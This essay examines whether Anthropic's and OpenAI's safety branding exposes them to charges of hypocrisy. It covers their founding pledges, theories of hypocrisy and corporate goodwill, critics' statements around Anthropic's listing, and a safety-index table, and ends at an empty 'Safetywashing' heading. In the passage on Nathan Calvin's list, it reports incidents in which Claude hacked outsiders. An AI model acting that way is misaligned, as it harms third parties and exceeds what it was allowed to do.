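# Safety Branding and Charges of Hypocrisy as a Weak Point of AI Labs

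## What safety-focused labs promised and what a charge of hypocrisy says

Safety branding is a company's public claim to be more careful about AI's dangers than its rivals, made to win staff, customers, investors or political trust. These dangers include models acting outside their developers' control and criminals using models to break into computer systems. The companies that have relied most on safety branding are two American ones, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) in its early years and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Both sell the technology they warn about, which invites accusations of hypocrisy. Whether these accusations hurt them more than they would hurt other companies, and whether they change what the two companies do, depends first on exactly what the companies promised.

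### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. OpenAI (2015) wrote in its founding announcement that its goal was to advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel had committed $1 billion. The founders wrote that they hoped the goal and the nonprofit structure would be "what matters most to the best in the field", so they were recruiting researchers as much as stating a principle.

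The word "safely" has since disappeared from a sentence in that announcement. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced the text on the day it came out, when it said OpenAI wanted AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later. In June 2026 the page on OpenAI's site read "as possible". The edit may be trivial, but critics collect changes like this.

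The promises became more specific in 2018, when OpenAI published a Charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", using the legal term for what a trustee owes a beneficiary. It also pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. The same Charter committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it held that safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A charge of hypocrisy therefore needs more than the fact that OpenAI raced ahead, since OpenAI had announced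 that it would.

OpenAI did not remain purely a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company to raise billions for computing and offer staff "startup-like equity". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared OpenAI's tax filings and found that every filing had mentioned safety in some form until the one released in November 2025. OpenAI said the words had changed to serve the same goal. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, replied that a mission without safety in it makes the boards harder to hold to account. Both have a point, since the shortened mission was hardly new and is almost word for word the one in the 2018 Charter, but the Charter followed it directly with a set of safety commitments.

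### Why seven people left to found Anthropic

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) gives the usual account of the split, based on interviews with several former employees. Anthropic's seven founders, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI mainly because they felt that its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control so powerful a technology. Some of the former employees also cited personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by To Vima, covers the personal conflict in more detail, describing years of quarrels over who ran which project, who got the credit, and who was invited to meet Barack Obama.

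Dario Amodei's own account of Anthropic's founding is about character. In an interview reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025), he said that an AI company's leaders must be people "whose motivations are sincere", and that otherwise an employee is "just contributing to something bad". According to Business Today (2026), he similarly told Bloomberg in 2026 that there was no point in arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust. Anthropic's founding story is therefore close to a charge of hypocrisy against OpenAI, and others can apply the same standard to Anthropic. The Journal reported that in a memo from his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei divided AI companies into "market" and "public-good" companies and put the ideal mix at 75% public good and 25% market. Colleagues at Anthropic now describe a brand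 strategy that presents the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals.

The founders wrote some of this into the company's legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the company's stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company appoints four of the seven directors, but the seven founders can dissolve the Trust if they act together with a majority of voting shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the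 Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

### Who the promise is for

A safety brand has five audiences, and each can withhold something different from the company. Recruits can decline to join, and employees can leave. This matters most with employees who joined largely because of the company's stated purpose and might leave if they stopped believing in it. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, though the company now employs more than 5,000 people.

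Business customers can delay a purchase or buy from another company. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* listed damage to "enterprise trust" among the consequences of a model misbehaving, and expected Anthropic, which has built its brand on safety, to address this risk more fully than nearly all its competitors. Investors, who put a record $81.3 billion into Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, can hold back capital or sell their shares, but their influence does not necessarily favour caution. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the company makes safety decisions that hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to put pressure on the company.

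Officials control contracts, rules and access. OpenAI courted them early, when Clark (2018) described its mission and safety research to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company had refused to open its models to all lawful uses, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost that business by keeping to a limit it had set, so officials do not all want the same thing from a safety brand. The public can withhold its business and goodwill. After OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on February 28, some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude, according to Desmarais (2026) in *OpenAI just changed its principles.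 Here’s what’s changing*.

A company's exposure is how likely it is to face a charge of hypocrisy and how much it would lose with these groups if they believed the charge. Exposure gives critics leverage only if the threat of that loss changes what the company does.

### The four parts of the charge

A charge of hypocrisy against a company has four parts: a standard the company professed, its own conduct that breaks the standard, a benefit it gained from professing the standard, and an audience that cares.

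A charge of hypocrisy depends mostly on an undeserved moral benefit, which people tend to leave out when they describe it. *From Inconsistency to Hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) reviews research on how people react when someone says one thing and does another. It concludes that the mismatch is neither good nor bad in itself. People condemn it when they notice it and interpret it as a claim to a moral benefit the person hasn't earned, such as being trusted, looking virtuous or having the right to judge others. Its running example is Ron Shaich, a former head of the Panera Bread chain, who championed workers' rights and replaced many cashiers with machines. Observers will call him a hypocrite if they think he wanted the praise without the expense, but not if they think he could not afford both the cashiers and decent wages. For an AI lab, the moral benefits are fairly concrete: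 researchers choose it over a rival, officials take its word, and it gains the standing to liken competitors to tobacco companies, as Amodei has done.

Effron and colleagues aim to describe what ordinary people count as hypocrisy. In *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, Rossi asks the philosophical question of what hypocrisy is and reaches a similar answer. On his account, hypocrisy is an inconsistency that shows one of four vices: pretentiousness, self-righteousness, complacency, or partiality towards oneself and one's own. In each case, the hypocrite represents himself as better than he is. Only pretentiousness, as Rossi defines it, requires seeking some advantage, so his account is wider than the four-part charge, which always includes a gain.

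The accuser's motives are also worth examining. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy*, a psychology article, hypothesizes that people mostly point out inconsistency in others when they want to dismiss a message that threatens them. AI companies have many such motives. Amodei argues for regulation that Nvidia, the chipmaker, opposes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is among those credited with the view that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the whole industry. Lichtenberg reported that Amodei called this an "outrageous lie". A charge made from self-interest can still be true, and it needs checking against the four parts like any other.

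### What the charge leaves out

A hypocrite, unlike a liar, may believe everything he says. In one study that Effron and colleagues cite, 75% of students thought it hypocritical for a tattooed parent to forbid her daughter a tattoo, though few people would doubt that the parent meant it. Critics who accuse a lab of hypocrisy therefore do not have to prove that its executives are insincere, which they could seldom do anyway. An executive's evident sincerity also does not refute the charge.

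Falling short despite an honest effort is not hypocrisy either. Rossi imagines a preacher who breaks his own rule once, is horrified, confesses in public and resigns. He is weak, but not a hypocrite. Rossi does count as a hypocrite a second preacher who keeps breaking the rule, feels briefly guilty each time, and goes on blaming others for the same thing without changing his own behaviour. Confession appears to matter to ordinary people too: in research that Effron and colleagues describe, people who condemned a behaviour while openly admitting to it themselves were not penalized for the inconsistency. A lab that misses its own deadline for a safeguard, announces this and holds back the model has failed without being hypocritical, whereas a lab that releases the model and keeps advertising the safeguard is more like the second preacher.

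It is harder to tell from outside whether a change of mind is honest. Rossi's example is Polly, a young geologist who calls it deeply immoral to work for an oil company. She then learns that the starting salary is $500,000, and a few weeks later she takes a job with BP on the grounds that the climate science has turned out to be "a lot murkier" than she thought. The salary may have led her to read more, and to read honestly, or it may have biased her reading. The timing is suspicious but does not settle which. A lab that finds its old rule unworkable just as the rule becomes expensive is in the same position. Being open about the change does not fully excuse it either, especially for labs with a safety brand, which argue on moral grounds nearly all the time. Effron and colleagues report experiments in which political leaders switched sides on an issue. Participants found the switch more hypocritical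 when the leader had first argued on moral grounds than when he had argued from cost, even if they approved of the new position.

Anthropic's main defence is that building AI itself is the lesser evil. Amodei builds AI despite having put the chance that it destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In an essay of September 2026, which NPR quoted, he argued that declining to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, that building too fast would be reckless, and that Anthropic had "sought a middle way". A company that professes this does not break its own standard merely by building dangerous models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". That is a charge of recklessness, which would be far worse than hypocrisy if true. It becomes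 a charge of hypocrisy if critics can show that Anthropic has dropped the care that was its reason for building AI at all. Amodei gave them a way to test this on the day of the listing, when he promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe. Lesser-evil reasoning can excuse almost any next step unless the company has said beforehand what it would refuse to do.

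### Three invented labs

Suppose a lab called Quarry sells powerful models and has never said anything about safety beyond a promise to obey the law. If someone uses one of its models to attack a hospital, critics can call Quarry negligent, perhaps rightly, but not hypocritical, because it never claimed a higher standard and nobody gave it credit for one. Quarry avoids the charge of hypocrisy even though it may well be the most dangerous company in the field.

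A hypothetical lab, Tiller, promises never to release a model before outsiders have tested it. After four years it drops the rule because the tests take a year and rivals release without waiting. It publishes these reasons and the date of the change, and removes the promise from its job adverts. From then on, its conduct matches its stated policy. But in a sense it still owes something to the people who joined, bought or invested because of the old promise, since it keeps what they gave. Former staff can fairly say that Tiller broke its word. They need more evidence to call it hypocritical, such as signs that its stated reasons are a pretext or that it still exploits the reputation the old promise earned it.

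Lantern made the same promise and still prints "independently tested" on its home page, but it has rewritten the rule in an appendix so that its own staff do the testing. Once someone reads the appendix and objects, all four parts of the charge are present. The new rule may be sensible, but Lantern is at fault for still using the old one to gain trust.

Real companies are harder to sort into Tillers and Lanterns. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, which is Tiller's policy. But as Desmarais pointed out, the document does not mention the pledge in OpenAI's Charter to step aside for a safer project. Altman neither withdrew the pledge nor explained its absence, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. OpenAI could answer that the pledge stands and that no project has yet triggered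 it. Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 to link its models' dangerous abilities to the safeguards they must have. Its changes to that policy are hard to classify in the same way.

People who follow AI labs draw different conclusions about how safety branding affects them. Some think it makes a lab more vulnerable than a rival that promises little, because critics can quote its promises and it attracts staff and customers who would punish a breach. Others think it protects a lab, because a reputation for care leads people to interpret doubtful conduct kindly and forgive what they would condemn in a rival. Still others worry that punishing broken promises teaches labs to promise less, until the safest course for any company is to promise little.

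## The view that safety branding makes a lab easier to attack

The main argument for seeing safety branding as a weak point is that by promising to be careful, a company gives its critics a standard to judge it by. If two labs do the same thing, the one that promised more will be easier to attack.

### How a promise helps critics

Critics can quote Anthropic's own statements against it, whereas critics of Quarry, the invented lab that has promised only to obey the law, would have to propose a standard that Quarry could say it never agreed to. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models and would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later described its own models as advancing the frontier, without clearly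 acknowledging, in the critic's view, that the policy had changed. The critic also holds the company to an essay on its core views, reading it as a commitment to "sound the alarm" or push for pauses if the evidence looked bad. The essay is better evidence than the early impressions because anyone can check it, while people remember conversations differently.

Critics of a safety-focused lab also need not persuade anyone that safety matters. In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, ControlAI recalls that the makers of leaded petrol and cigarettes spent decades obscuring the harm their products did, so campaigners had to prove that harm before they could blame anyone for it. Anthropic's executives describe the danger themselves. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has said the "ultimate risk" is allowing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. But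 Anthropic can still defend itself as the lesser evil, so critics have to show that its involvement makes things worse.

A breach is more newsworthy when the company has a reputation for care, because it is more surprising. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, contrasted Anthropic's warnings with its products in a six-month timeline and called the company the industry's "self-appointed safety leader". Two blog posts from June 2026 allow a rough comparison with OpenAI. Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI. About a week later, OpenAI published a post, co-written by Altman, that also mentioned slowing development "when needed". ControlAI thought both posts equally vague, but it described a "media frenzy" over Anthropic's and a smaller reaction to OpenAI's. Anthropic's safety brand may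 explain the difference, but so may the timing. The second company to say something makes less news, and Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public only days before its post.

People with very different views of AI can make the same charge of hypocrisy, because it compares a company's words with its own deeds. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", meaning that it advertises its products by describing them as frighteningly powerful. Someone who believes this probably thinks the danger is exaggerated. Heidy Khlaaf, whose comments the AI Now Institute reported, thinks Anthropic pays too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the everyday errors of chatbots. When the company loosened its safety policy in February 2026, she said it was dropping a "veneer of safety"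 that no longer served its interests. A campaigner who expects AI to cause human extinction can disagree with Khlaaf and the "doom marketing" critics about the dangers of AI and still agree with them that the safety talk is self-serving.

Finally, people who chose the lab for its promise may feel cheated. According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned in September. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reported his view that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters, as Nolan reported. But Coxon had also called the safety work at Anthropic sincere and hard to protect while competitors kept moving. Anthropic's brand mainly explains why he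 joined. His complaint is closer to a charge of recklessness than of hypocrisy, and he also made it against OpenAI, which has a weaker safety brand.

People who want a safe AI lab cannot judge its safety just by using the product, because a model that will fail badly next year may work perfectly today. They have to rely on what the lab tells them and on its record of keeping its word, so when it breaks its word, they lose part of what they came for. A crisp maker whose customers came for the taste and the price is in a different position. If a newspaper reports that it underpays its potato farmers, the crisps taste the same as before, and customers have to care about the farmers before they will stop buying. Customers who use Claude because it writes good code are more like the crisp buyers, and a charge of hypocrisy alone gives them little reason to leave.

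Selling safety also reminds people of danger, a lesson Gioino (2026) draws from the airlines and applies to Anthropic. On this account, the general public was reminded that all AI companies, Anthropic included, were bringing about a dystopian future, and did not come to see Anthropic as the one company willing to be honest about AI's risks. If that is right, Anthropic gets little public goodwill for its warnings, while critics can still quote them.

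### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic used its safety branding when it sold its shares, telling investors in the opening pages of the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, that its legal form reflected a commitment to AI safety and responsibility. According to Nolan, the risks listed in the filing include Dario Amodei's reputation. Amodei has argued that the leaders of an AI company must be sincere, so his reputation would suffer directly if people believed a charge of hypocrisy.

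Lawyers write such warnings defensively, listing anything that might go wrong, because investors find it harder to sue over a loss that the company told them to expect. Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors, according to Chakravorti (2026). Before the filing came out, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock version, which began with the company declining to guarantee that its products would not bring down civilization. Mowshowitz, who read the actual filing closely, found that such documents are mostly repetitive boilerplate, but that some parts still matter.

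The warning about Amodei's reputation is weak evidence that a safety brand makes a company easier to hurt, because any company with a famous founder could include a similar one. But the prospectus does give critics a stronger source to quote than a blog post. The State of AI points out that the company makes its statements there under legal liability, whereas for five years talking about catastrophe had done it little harm and had helped set it apart from competitors.

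### The charge from the political right

David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, made the charge of hypocrisy in June 2026. He was replying on X to the Anthropic post about slowing down, which co-founder Jack Clark wrote with Marina Favaro. In the reply, which Outlook Business quotes, Sacks listed the company's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons and its warnings about office jobs and the end of humanity. He accused it of choosing to "race ahead anyway" and concluded, "you want the government to save us from... you".

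Sacks did not have to say whether he believed any of these warnings. He compared Anthropic's conduct with its own standard and implied that the company wanted something from the government in return. Safety campaigners use almost the same words to argue for strict laws, but coming from Sacks, they more naturally support distrust of a company that asks for regulation.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, attacked the same post on different grounds. He said that Anthropic did not actually want a pause and was preparing for its stock market listing, and he called the post a "cost-free piece of rhetoric". Bloomberg reported that the company had said a slowdown might help if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Anthropic did not offer in that post to stop alone. Clark told CNN in the same period that "we're going to keep building it", but continuing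 to build does not break a conditional offer. This defense answers Sacks's criticism better than Marcus's, because a company risks little by making an offer that depends on a condition it expects nobody to meet.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics from both directions signed the same text. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, had organised it. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS wrote only that it had "joined" a rare coalition, but six days later its newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #86* (2026), credited it with leading the effort. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, put the number of signatories at about 430 on the evening of November 19, and CAIS counted more than 1,000 by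 November 24.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* is three sentences long. In the first, the signatories point to Anthropic's own warnings that people could lose control of recursively self-improving AI, or that it could put too much power in a few hands, and object that the company "races to build it first". In the second, they accuse it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" after quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". These two sentences contain all four parts of a charge of hypocrisy. In the third, the signatories go beyond the charge of hypocrisy, declaring that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and calling on readers to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

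In the introduction, the signatories explain why they named only one company. They accept that Anthropic's rivals are also racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by the same method. They single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation to advance its commercial and political ambitions. Critics have seldom said so openly that a lab's safety brand made it their target.

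The names on the site include AI safety researchers such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, open-source advocates such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics signed, as did the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a former prime minister of Nepal. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos and wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed, as did three leaders of PauseAI, which wants AI development paused. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said that the members "disagree on almost everything" but share a fear of any company that "convinces itself" that its power is good for everyone. That criticism is compatible with Anthropic's leaders being sincere.

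Such a broad coalition needed a loosely worded statement. Accelerationists can read "self-serving regulation" as rules that would burden Anthropic's competitors, while safety campaigners can read it as rules too weak to restrain Anthropic. The statement also contains no demand that the company could meet, and Verdon and PauseAI could hardly have agreed on one.

CAIS was more specific in its own announcement. According to Constantin, it accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The prospectus supports the first accusation. In Mowshowitz's reading, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without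 it. But Anthropic put the plan and the warnings in the same public document, so it hid neither from investors.

The accusation about lobbying rests partly on a draft federal bill that leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that policymakers had asked to see the company's published proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some measures the company would like to see in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that this doesn't answer the objection, because people treat a bill that a company circulates as what the company is asking for. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how many state laws it would have overridden. That is a serious criticism of a company with a safety brand,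 though it doesn't show that Anthropic wrote the bill for its own benefit.

### The Future of Life Institute's statement

The same day, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The institute announced that its chair, Max Tegmark, and president, Anthony Aguirre, had signed the MisAnthropic Statement, and it added a longer list of accusations. Tegmark wrote that Anthropic's executives "wear two faces", warning in public of systems that could cause extinction while pressing ahead in private and boasting to investors of a "competitive advantage". He asked people to consider, before the shares went on sale, whether the return was worth risking their loved ones' lives.

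The institute drew most of its evidence from Anthropic itself. In 2023 the company warned that using advanced AI in AI research could speed up catastrophic risks. The same year, a leaked presentation promised investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". In September 2026 Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". A month later the prospectus disclosed that Claude was writing over 90% of its own code. The institute also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI behave as intended, as putting the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%.

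The list shows how much material a safety brand gives critics, but it supports some of Tegmark's claims better than others. The 2023 presentation fits his picture of a company that says one thing in public and another in private, but the prospectus does not, because it is public. He also called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies", though the institute gave no matching figures for the others to support that comparison. ControlAI had argued in June that OpenAI was pursuing the same goal and stating it just as clearly. Amodei's standard also permits pursuing the goal carefully, so the dispute is about whether Anthropic is being careful, which the percentage of code that Claude writes cannot show.

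Unlike the wider coalition, Aguirre made demands. He wrote that if Anthropic was serious, it should immediately stop its drive for recursive self-improvement and push for binding legislation requiring its competitors to do the same.

Anthropic gave Nolan a general defence of its record later that month. A spokesperson said it had sought to create "a race to the top on safety", to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Amodei had similarly written, in an earlier statement on American leadership in AI, that there were "products we will not build and risks we will not take", whatever money they would bring in. The spokesperson's argument bears on the charge of hypocrisy because it gives a reason to doubt that the company's gain is undeserved. On this theory, rivals will copy careful practices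 only if they see that those practices are profitable, so Anthropic has to profit from its reputation for the plan to work. The defence depends on the practices being real and on rivals copying them.

Anthropic could also point out that its branding implies it is safer than its rivals, which can be true even if, as the signatories say, it is not a safe company. Mowshowitz thinks a company can "be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

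### Rivals among the signatories

Some signatories had reasons to oppose Anthropic whatever it had promised, and for them its safety brand may be a pretext. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor, and now runs another company, River AI. Wolf's company distributes openly available models, and Verdon and the programmer George Hotz run their own technology companies. The head of the Authors Guild may well have had copyright in mind. PauseAI and ControlAI want to stop every company from building superintelligence, including those that never mention safety.

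This objection applies to a minority of the names. Of the roughly 90 people the site lists, only about ten run or invest in technology companies, and none gives OpenAI, Google or Meta as a current employer. About half hold or have held academic posts. Academics can have grudges too, but several of these are pure mathematicians with no obvious commercial stake or reason to help xAI.

A safety brand can make a company easier to attack even when its critics are using the brand as a pretext. A competitor could not have persuaded Nobel laureates to sign a complaint that Anthropic was taking its customers, but it could sign one about broken promises, because people with no stake in its business would sign too. ControlAI accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of the same double talk in June, but in November its founder signed a statement against Anthropic alone. This suggests that hostility toward labs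 and the choice of which one to target have separate causes.

Anthropic's stock market listing may explain that choice just as well as its safety brand does, since Anthropic was the company in the news that week. OpenAI has hired lawyers for its own listing, which will provide a fairer comparison. If a coalition of similar size and breadth forms against OpenAI just before it lists, then Anthropic's listing probably mattered more than its brand.

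The signatories' motives matter more for whether critics can win concessions. Someone who signed because Anthropic weakened a pledge might be satisfied if the company restored it. A competitor, or a campaigner who wants no lab to build superintelligence, would still object. If Anthropic's managers believe that most of their critics would object either way, they have little reason to make a concession, even if the criticism hurts the company.

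## The view that a safety reputation protects a lab

A reputation for safety may also protect a lab when something goes wrong, because people who already think well of the lab can see the failure as an honest mistake. If most people react this way, safety branding makes a lab harder to hurt, even though it gives critics more to quote.

### Goodwill as insurance

The usual version of this argument comes from management theory. Godfrey (2005), in *The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, summed it up as "good deeds earn chits", meaning favours that a company can call in later. Some of a company's most valuable assets are relationships: employees' attachment, regulators' acceptance, partners' trust and customers' belief in the brand. No insurer will cover them, partly because nobody can reliably estimate the loss and partly because companies often damage them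 deliberately, as when they close a factory. Godfrey argues that charitable giving can serve as insurance for these relationships.

He takes the mechanism from criminal law, where an offence traditionally requires both a bad act and a bad mind, meaning that the person intended the harm, knew it would happen, or was negligent or reckless. People can't observe a company's state of mind, so they infer it from the company's character, and they treat past good deeds as evidence of that character. A company with a good record should therefore lose less trust and face milder punishment when it does some harm.

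This works only if the good deed fits the audience's values and the audience believes it is sincere. If either condition fails, the deed counts against the company. AT&T gave money to Planned Parenthood for years, then stopped in 1990 under pressure from opponents of abortion. In Godfrey's view, supporters of abortion rights could now conclude that AT&T's support had never been sincere, while opponents had no reason to give it credit for a change they had forced.

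Godfrey also models how much goodwill a company should buy. If its relationships are worth L, and α is the chance that it will do something to destroy them, it should spend at most the expected loss, p = αL. A lab with relationships worth $100 billion and a 5% chance of destroying them would spend up to $5 billion. Nobody can measure these quantities well, but the formula implies that a company should buy more goodwill the more likely it thinks it is to do harm. Generous spending on a reputation for safety is therefore not much evidence that a lab is safe.

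Godfrey was writing about charity, but he thinks the same logic covers other good works that the law does not require and that go beyond a company's direct business dealings. Safety work at an AI lab fits this description only in part, since customers also pay for models that behave reliably. His article was theoretical, but *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* (Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen, 2009) later tested the theory on 178 legal and regulatory actions and found that only some kinds of good works protected companies.

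### How it could protect an AI lab

Godfrey expects goodwill to help a company most when other evidence about its character is unclear, either because the law is undeveloped or because people disagree about what is right. Both are true of the most advanced AI. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a lab released a model too early, so they rely on what they already think of the lab.

An October 2026 argument between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, shows how this can work. By Mowshowitz's account, Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed at odds with its mission. They included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration" rather than the model's goals, which it later walked back.

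Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had helped safety and cost the company money. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, picked out Anthropic's decisions to hold back its Mythos model for four months and to turn away companies under Chinese control. He also cited its support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was very unpopular. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter and two other items on Calvin's list better, and defended the rest as ordinary business or necessary flexibility.

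Amodei himself pointed out that a hostile reader could find a selfish motive for every decision on his list. Mowshowitz did not think any of them was a "nefarious" scheme, although he suspected that other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several cases. He was similarly charitable about the company's leaked draft bill. He called the situation "quite bad" but mostly attributed it to Anthropic's head of federal affairs not understanding, or at least not acknowledging, what was wrong with the bill. Godfrey's theory predicts this reaction. But Mowshowitz objected to the bill as strongly as ever, so the goodwill affected his view of Anthropic's motives more than his view of its conduct.

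Officials may extend similar trust. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) argues that where binding rules are missing, policymakers, researchers and the public often rely on the companies' own accounts of safety. Congressional offices wanted to see Anthropic's proposals drafted as a bill, a kind of access that most of the company's critics lack. Anthropic's size may explain this access as well as its reputation does. Journalists often ask safety researchers what to make of a lab's latest announcement, so a lab on good terms with those researchers can expect gentler coverage.

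Employees' trust is probably the most valuable, since they see the lapses first. Godfrey describes committed employees as people who stay because they want to. Such employees will listen to a manager's explanation before assuming the worst. Their trust is also hard to keep as a company grows. Former employees and others familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to maintain its safety-conscious culture.

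### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

Anthropic also benefits from comparison with its rivals. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls that strategy "deeply flawed" but grants that Anthropic's models are less prone to everyday misbehaviour than OpenAI's. The newest independent ranking, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), puts Anthropic first.

Seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Their evidence came from public documents and the companies' survey answers, and ran up to June 3, 2026. They graded against an absolute standard and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. The table shows the overall results and three of the six areas, on a scale where a plain A is worth 4.0.

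| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
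| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

On these grades, Anthropic is better than its rivals but still far from good. It does worst on existential safety, which concerns the danger AI poses to humanity as a whole, and it does no better there than OpenAI. Reviewers called the industry's efforts in that area "entirely inadequate".

The index also lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, but not Anthropic, as companies whose leaders' reassuring public messages diverge from their commercial conduct and their stance on legislation, which is close to a charge of hypocrisy. However, the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to "restore credibility" and reverse its retreat from commitments to pause. Reviewers also criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians.

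Anthropic may have come first because it is the most careful of the nine labs, or because reviewers, who knew which company they were grading, expected it to be. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, Anthropic's best area, and a lab that publishes a lot can do well on those without its models being any safer. eWeek similarly warned in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

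The institute probably didn't rank Anthropic first out of favouritism. Four months after it published the ranking, its chair, Max Tegmark, called Anthropic the guiltiest of the AI companies. The two judgements are compatible, since a careful company may still be the most dangerous if it is moving fastest. But coming first in the index did not protect Anthropic from criticism by the institute's chair.

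### Safetywashing

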